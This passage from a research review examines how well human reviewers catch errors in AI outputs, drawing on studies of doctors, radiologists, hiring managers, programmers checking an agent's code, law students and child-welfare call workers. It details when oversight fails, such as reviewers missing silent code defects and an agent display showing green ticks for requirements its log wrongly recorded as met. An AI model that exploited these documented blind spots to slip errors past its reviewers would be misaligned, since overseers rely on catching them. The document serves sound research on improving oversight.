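Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Each drop in accuracy is measured against their accuracy with correct suggestions, so part of it may come from losing the help those suggestions gave. The simulated product was also wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

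A smaller study did compare readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both ways while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. Because the same people read the same cases, this is better evidence that the missing prompt itself caused misses. This is the second form of automation bias, in which people overlook what the system did not flag.

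That result concerns only the cancers the AI missed. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and readers without it found 5.0. So AI can make people worse at finding the cancers it misses and still raise the total number they find.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested wrong advice from the language model ChatGPT-4o in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to Sánchez, the trial involved 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model. Some doctors, chosen at random, got the model's ordinary suggestions, and the others got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The second group diagnosed less accurately.

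KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university announcement of a talk on the research, gives the drop as 14 percentage points "relative to unassisted physicians". However, the abstract of the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a comparison with error-free AI advice. Because the doctors were randomly assigned, the trial shows that the errors made them less accurate than they would have been with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no AI.

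*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than people were without AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased output removed much of that benefit. Specialists did not improve even with good output.

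People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez reports an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a better comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. An AI assistant, also built on GPT-4o models, listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in a randomly chosen set of consultations. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them.

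The assistant made real errors, so the researchers did not have to plant any. When it was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden. Doctors often reached the same wrong answer without seeing the suggestion, probably because the cases were hard and the obvious diagnosis was wrong, so automation bias does not explain all of the 56%.

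The remaining 17 points might be the effect of seeing the suggestion, but the study is too small to be sure. The estimated odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion range from slightly lower to about five times higher when the doctor could see it than when the doctor couldn't. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up, so the percentages don't describe ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

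The choice of reviewer matters because a doctor who tends to make the same mistakes as a model will agree with many of its errors, even if she pays close attention and doesn't trust it at all. To catch those errors, she would need information that the model did not have, because more vigilance would not help her much.

### Hiring and lending

In hiring and lending, reviewers have to detect discrimination, which is harder to see in a single output than a wrong diagnosis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory system's recommendations as often as the fair one's.

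The reviewers could still have overridden some recommendations. If they had rejected 30% of the discriminatory recommendations and 30% of the fair ones, they would have been using their own judgement, but their overrides would not have shown which system was at fault. A reviewer is useful as a safeguard only if she rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

Human oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was discriminatory. Participants showed less gender bias in their decisions when they used the fair system, though their own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also indicated a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

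Discrimination is hard to catch partly because the evidence is spread over many cases. If a system recommends one of two qualified applicants, either choice can look reasonable. It may take a review of hundreds of decisions to show that the system consistently favors men.

A University of Washington team led by Kyra Wilson (2025) added a comparison with people who had no AI. It recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. The applications were of similar quality, and names and memberships of community groups signalled whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants who had no AI, or a simulated AI without racial preferences, chose candidates from all groups at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants using it favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

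People chose evenly without the biased advice, so the experiment is good evidence that the advice changed their decisions. The Joint Research Centre's participants are more like the people who do this work in companies. Together, the two experiments make it hard to argue that a manager's approval protects applicants from a biased system. However, neither experiment followed real vacancies, where a manager might interview the candidates before choosing.

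### Code that passes its tests

Software written by AI agents can run, pass its tests and still be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* gave each of its 36 participants six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic test fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the test did not detect. Participants had to get the test to pass before moving on, and the researchers told them that it covered only basic functions.

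One task was to add up a customer's charges. The planted defect made the program ignore refunds, so a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 left a balance of 50 instead of zero. Running the task's example might not reveal this. A reviewer had to think of testing a refund, or read the code closely enough to notice that it didn't handle refunds.

People readily identified the visible defects. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers classified what people had typed, run and asked the agent, and worked out where each attempt ended:

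| What happened to the silent defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| The participant made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
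| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did no checking of their own. The largest group checked in a way that could not have exposed the defect, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Telling this group to check their work would probably not have helped much, because they already believed they were checking it. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

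Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

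A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while, and one correct output may be enough to undo most of that caution. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the apparent drop could be partly due to chance or to harder tasks.

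### Noticing an error and acting on it

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice it and then act on it, and either step can fail. In the coding study, participants had not noticed nearly all of the defects that went unfixed. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through targeted checks.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, seems to show a much wider gap. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced 34 of the 120 AI scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale, but later discarded eight of these as unsuitable, leaving 26 planted errors.

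The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores but with only 10% of the scores that the AI had got about right, so they could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent. They noticed bigger errors more often, flagging 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Yet they changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was planted, compared with 17% where it was correct. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own ratings.

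But the experts had already given their own scores before they saw the AI's. An expert who gave a video 4 for pacing, and then saw the AI give it 1, was right to keep her 4 if she thought the AI was wrong. It would be more worrying if she moved towards the false score. About 66 of the 312 ratings on planted errors changed, and about 11 of those (17%) moved towards the planted score and away from the reference score.

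So the study is good evidence about noticing, and shows that experts missed more than half of the errors. It is weak evidence about failure to act, because doing nothing was safe in the experiment. At the clinic, if the doctor has a vague doubt about the ibuprofen and takes no action, the patient receives the draft unchanged, which is dangerous. To properly measure the gap between noticing and acting, researchers would need an experiment in which the AI's output goes out unless the reviewer stops it, and would also need to ask reviewers what they noticed.

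In the Washington hiring study, even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor, or said the recommendations were unimportant to them, still favoured the group the AI favoured under some conditions. A low opinion of a system evidently doesn't prevent it from influencing a decision. By contrast, the doctors in Biro's experiment who edited a faulty draft did make changes, but didn't notice the part that mattered.

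### When reviewers did well

Reviewers sometimes perform well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's experimental medical language model. The cardiologists judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. They identified the hallucinations in most cases, and made fewer errors overall when working with the model. They often called the hallucinations mild. In one example, the model described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly mention. When a cardiologist questioned the model about a hallucination, it corrected itself. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

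Reviewers also did well with a naturally occurring error in an emergency department study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Auditors checked 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each used that draft to write a note, and five removed the false statement. The least experienced doctor left it in. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one error.

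The auditors also found six drafts that left something out. They compared these with the same six doctors' handwritten notes for the same patients, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. Without that comparison, the six omissions would have looked like AI failures. The handwritten notes suggest that doctors did not consider most of the missing details important.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common in those notes that reviewers had good reason to expect them. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

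In all these successes, the reviewer seems to have had something specific to compare the output with, such as the scan report or the treatment a patient had actually received. The programmer who forgot to test a refund had nothing like that on the screen. The ibuprofen draft is somewhere in between. The doctor can compare it with the kidney diagnosis if the two are shown together, but if the tool retrieved only the latest visit, she has to remember to look for the diagnosis. No experiment here varied only this factor, so the explanation remains a guess.

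### Why the accuracy of a team is a different measure

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) is sometimes cited as evidence about oversight. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a small difference. It did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

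People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, and tended to do better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The combination also outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and underperformed when it was the AI.

This is useful for finding out whether adding a person to an AI system, or an AI system to a person's work, improves results on average, but it doesn't measure how many AI errors the person catches. Suppose the clinic's tool is right in 900 of 1,000 drafts, and two doctors would each do worse alone.

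| | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct drafts spoiled, out of 900 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 60 | 70 | 89% |
| Second doctor | 10 | 0 | 91% |

By the meta-analysis's measure, the team does worse than the AI alone with the first doctor and better with the second. But the first doctor catches six times as many errors. If the errors are dangerous and a spoiled draft only gives a patient a clumsier reply, the clinic should prefer the first doctor. These numbers are invented, but any comparison of overall accuracy mixes missed errors with spoiled drafts.

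A person working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Median scores were 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors who had copied the model's answers, mistakes included, would have scored about 92%. The shortfall must therefore have come mainly from good answers that the doctors rejected, misunderstood, or never got because they asked less effectively. The trial did not measure which of these happened. It suggests that trusting a model too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much, at least when the model is much better than the person.

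A team's results can also improve while many errors get through. In the Spanish simulation, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 62% of consultations without the assistant's suggestions and 75% with them, but they may also have agreed with more of its mistakes. The experts in the teaching-video study scored videos more accurately after seeing the AI's genuine scores, but they left more than half of the planted ones unflagged. In either case, a provider could truthfully advertise the improvement, but a deployer would be wrong to take it as proof of effective oversight.

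The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, before current AI systems existed. If a person and an AI together perform worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person, this may happen more often now that models have improved. That is an extrapolation that more recent experiments would have to test.

### What planted errors leave out

Researchers can control what a reviewer sees by planting an error, and random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between groups. Experiments that do both are therefore good at showing that a wrong output caused a worse decision. They are much worse at predicting how many errors a particular clinic or employer will miss, partly because they contain so many planted errors.

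| Experiment | Outputs with planted errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 correct ones | Correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%), in one group only | Advice without planted errors |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 4 of 6 (67%), half of them visible | Correct code |
| Dong and colleagues | 34 of 120 (28%) | The experts' own earlier scores |

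Few organisations would keep using a tool that was wrong this often, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the catch rates of a third to a half in some of these experiments may be higher than deployers can expect. High error shares also make false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. In the teaching-video study, about 59% of the experts' flags were on planted errors. If only 3% of the outputs had been wrong, as in the clinic example, about one flag in eight would have been right.

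The choice of errors matters at least as much. In the coding study, participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the refund task but in 8% of attempts at the Conflicts task. The researchers had tried out the tasks beforehand without discovering this difference. They would have reported that people catch most silent defects if they had used six like the refund error, or almost none if they had used six like the one in Conflicts. Dong and colleagues used only errors that an expert could verify from the video. This tests attention fairly, but reviewers cannot check some real errors.

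Researchers can't easily reproduce the pressures of the job either, and it is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. A doctor who answers real patients has a licence to protect, so she might read more closely than Biro's participants did, but she also has many drafts to clear and patients waiting, which might make her read less closely. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested did worse at work than in the laboratory.

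People in a study may also suspect a trick. After the first three coding tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and one participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice or the feedback itself could explain this, but some people may have improved because they had worked out what the experiment was about. A doctor who uses the same drafting tool every day wouldn't get that hint.

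The age of the models tested is another reason for caution. Two of the medical studies, including one published in September 2026, used GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Experiments with planted errors become outdated more slowly than those with natural errors because the researchers choose the errors, but they can only guess what mistakes newer models will make. If better models make fewer obvious errors, the remaining ones may be more like the silent defects in the coding study than a misspelled drug name.

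Finally, most of these experiments lasted for one or a few sessions, and reviewers' performance may change over months of use. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for growths that can become cancer. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If AI caused the drop, a test of new users would overestimate how well the same people could check the system a few months later.

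## Experiments on making human review work better

Reviewers often miss more than half of the errors that researchers plant, so researchers have looked for ways to help them. Providers can change what the reviewer sees, such as explanations, confidence scores and links to evidence. Deployers decide who reviews, how much time reviewers get and whether they form their own view before seeing the AI's output. A change that makes reviewers suspicious of every output leads them to catch more errors but also to flag more correct outputs, so experiments need to measure both.

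### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce an AI system's risks only if she meets four conditions. For the doctor with the ibuprofen draft, they are:

- causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome, for example with a discard button that works
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise the risk, including the patient's kidney diagnosis
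- self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull task can take away
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm and not just to empty her inbox

Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and did not test them experimentally. They deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. But the conditions help explain why some remedies fail, because supplying one achieves little if another is missing. A warning that the tool makes mistakes may make the doctor want to check more carefully, but she can't learn from it that this patient has kidney disease.

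### Explanations and links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of explanations in which 308 US adults each received eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
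|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Source links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and source links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, which reduced false alarms but also lowered the catch rate. Source links reduced false alarms and raised the catch rate. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the gain in the catch rate. All the catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made the false answers look plausible.

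Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened at least one link, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they opened none. More careful people may also be more likely to click, so opening links may not explain the whole difference.

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the reader can check. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected 30% of wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 17% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

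The effort needed to check an AI's answer seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people in medicine defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify. A paragraph on why ibuprofen relieves knee pain could therefore make the clinic's draft more dangerous. Displaying the kidney diagnosis beside the drug's name would let the doctor find the error in seconds.

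Asking the AI to reconsider may not be a good substitute for evidence. In a preliminary study for the Theta experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then challenged it with prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". The participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Confidence displays and withheld advice

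A provider can also tell reviewers how certain the system is, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect. A confidence score can direct attention to a doubtful draft, but the doctor still has to find what is wrong with it. A high score on a wrong draft may also mislead her.

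Some systems withhold their advice when they are likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this in a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time, and the other received it only for a random selection of decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while those who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

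All of the advice was sound, so accepting more of it meant fewer false alarms, and the experiment could not measure how often people catch bad advice. A confident doctor might reject fewer good drafts from a selective tool, but she might also approve more of the bad drafts it still shows her.

### Showing an agent's steps

An AI agent that uses a computer may take dozens of steps before it answers, and any of them can go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people locate such errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and logs its actions with screenshots.

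In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. With a flowchart of the steps, participants caught 39% of wrong results and wrongly rejected 8% of correct ones. With a cited summary, they caught 52% and wrongly rejected 17%. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65% and wrongly rejected none. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the variation may reflect the tasks' difficulty. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable,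 which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can mislead in the same way as a fluent explanation.

In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the log. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one. Accuracy was higher with the new display (77.1%, against 72.9%), but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. The improvement came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none.

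People who found an error seemed to do so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 without it, though a difference of this size could be due to chance in such a small study. People who missed an error were more confident that the result was correct when they used the display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 without it). The display may have contributed to this because it relied on the agent's log, and showed a green tick beside a requirement even if the log wrongly recorded it as met.

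### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Deployers can ask reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a set of methods that make people think about a case instead of quickly accepting the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists them among the remedies that work. But people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

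Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, possibly because an early judgement protects people only if they have enough evidence to make a good one.

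Forcing people to think about an AI's plan has also produced weak results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

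People who answered the questions about assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who considered changed steps, but not significantly fewer than those who did neither exercise. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes these questions as the most effective at reducing overreliance. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without exercises. False alarms did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The experiment therefore provides little reason to add either exercise. Participants rated the exercise about changed steps as more helpful, although those who did it missed the most errors, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to what works.

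At the clinic, a doctor who wrote every reply before seeing the draft would lose most of the time the tool saves. It would take less time if she made only the dangerous decision first. For example, she could list any drugs the patient should avoid before the draft appears.

### Bias tests, warnings and training

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people copied a biased AI's preferences. Bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, according to the university's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). In this test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate, in this case race and social status.

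The research paper supports a narrower claim. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that people who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. Overall, the test had a statistically significant effect on how people treated high-status and low-status jobs, but no direct comparison between conditions was significant.

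The 13% also does not measure how often people resisted the AI, because some of the simulated systems favoured candidates who went against stereotype. With those systems, choosing such candidates more often would have meant following the AI more closely. The experiment does not show that an implicit-bias test improves the catch rate.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that warnings work. Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor already distrusted it, which is what a warning tries to achieve. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were still 45% less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without AI. They gave their ratings after making their choices, so this is only indirect evidence about warnings. But distrust alone did not give reviewers epistemic access to the bias, which was visible only across many applications.

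Training may work better when it includes the kinds of mistakes a system makes. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a system's errors during training can get better at spotting those errors later, but they note that results on training are inconsistent. General instruction does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still misled them. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

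Professional experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents in a simulation and found that those at the higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of showing the bias. The sample was small, and the residents read written descriptions rather than images. A clinic could assign its riskiest drafts to senior doctors, but the earlier mammogram experiment suggests that seniority alone is not enough to prevent automation bias.

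### Time, second opinions and the reviewer's job

Lack of time may let errors through when courts review requests for default judgments. A US court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, so often nobody points out flaws in the case. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking each debt-collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 92 of these requests. Six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had granted all six.

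Law students did much better in a simulated review without AI. They rejected the case in eight of the 11 reviews where such a defect was present. They had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training, so extra time is only one possible explanation.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the effective remedies, although they help less the more the second reader tends to miss the same errors as the first. Feedback on past decisions is promising but harder to judge, because the earlier coding experiment could not separate its effect from that of practice.

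The design of the job may affect whether reviewers keep trying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure whether such selective checking caught more errors, and it could miss errors in answers that look straightforward.

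Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time and fear that they cannot justify the decision. A clinic that wants its doctors to report errors should therefore make reports quick to write and not require doctors to justify every correction.

### AI assistance for reviewers

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether AI could help with the court's work. Their assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks a case against seven legal requirements. It recommends whether to accept each one and quotes the supporting passages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, which produced 204 reviews in each group.

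The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 25.9%. On the five requirements with statistically significant time savings, students were 24% to 34% faster.

| Effect the defect should have had | Reviews with a defect | Defects caught, without and with AI | False alarms, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% |
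| Reduce the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% |
| Require an amendment | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% |

The improvement in catch rates is based on few cases, and in the first row it amounts to a single extra rejection. The fall in false alarms in the last row is more reliable because it is based on 160 reviews. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it in a file that averages 55 pages. This fits the finding that explanations help when checking is easier than doing the task.

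The experiment did not include an assistant without quotations, so it cannot show how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but followed some that people working without the assistant avoided. Students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements and slightly less accurate on the other, but these differences were not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the assistant's own accuracy, and a little from the students.

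Default judgments are a favourable case for AI assistance because the assistant was checking documents filed by debt-buying companies, and there was no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistakes. In the clinic, a second AI system might use the same model as the drafting tool or retrieve the same incomplete record. If both missed the kidney disease, the doctor might check the bad draft less carefully than she would have without the second system, because it had apparently passed a check. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI experiment could similarly repeat an error from the agent's log, and people who missed errors with that display were more confident.

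A different model would be somewhat safer, but it would still miss the diagnosis if it was given the same incomplete record. The drug check described earlier might be more useful than a second language model if it used the full medical record, which the first system lacked. Deployers should also test the combination with errors that both systems miss, because testing only with errors the checker can detect would make the doctor's performance look better than it is.

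### What this means for design and staffing

The most consistent finding is that explanations often make people accept more wrong answers, which has happened in several kinds of task. Forming a judgement first has worked repeatedly for single decisions, but it failed in the psychiatric experiment. One large experiment gives good support for source links, and the court study is consistent with it. The case for implicit-bias tests and new displays of an agent's steps is much weaker, because neither has been shown to raise the catch rate.

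Providers have the most influence over epistemic access. If the drafting tool hides the kidney diagnosis, even a rested, conscientious doctor may miss the error, and every clinic would have to do extra searching to find it. It makes sense for the provider to show that evidence on the screen and test whether this helps reviewers catch more errors. The new Magentic-UI display would have looked like a clear success if only speed or confidence had been measured.

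But deployers control how much time and attention reviewers can give this evidence. Gaube and colleagues recommend designing the technology, the reviewer's role and the organisation of work together. A provider could test its display at the pace a clinic expects, and the clinic could repeat the test with planted errors whenever it increases a doctor's workload. Most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source link, even though they had no patients waiting, and a doctor with forty drafts to clear might open even fewer.

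## Records of human review in deployed systems

Experiments show what reviewers do in an hour or two, usually with invented cases. Organisations that use AI systems keep records of real decisions made by staff with real workloads, sometimes over years. These records usually show what the system recommended and what the reviewer did, but seldom whether the recommendation was right. The most useful records therefore come from places where researchers could work that out later.

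### A child-welfare tool that showed wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child neglect and abuse. Its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and turns the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

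The tool often used faulty data because the database sometimes returned a zero instead of the number in a family's record, so many families looked less risky than they were. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores that workers had seen up to December 2017. This let them identify errors in real cases. Introducing such errors deliberately would have been unethical, because a child might have been in danger.

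Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the score on screen, the two rates would have been the same. They also seem to have chosen well, because the county went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

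Counts in a re-analysis with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), imply that flags were also missing from 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 reports that should have carried one. Workers investigated those reports about as often as the ones that did show the flag.

This does not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who heard an alarming call and looked up the family's history might have investigated regardless of the score on the screen. But workers did not ignore the tool completely, because after its launch they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%. The fault also affected some kinds of cases more than others. Families whose scores were too low were riskier than families with the same corrected score and no error, so workers may have been responding to dangers that even the corrected score missed.

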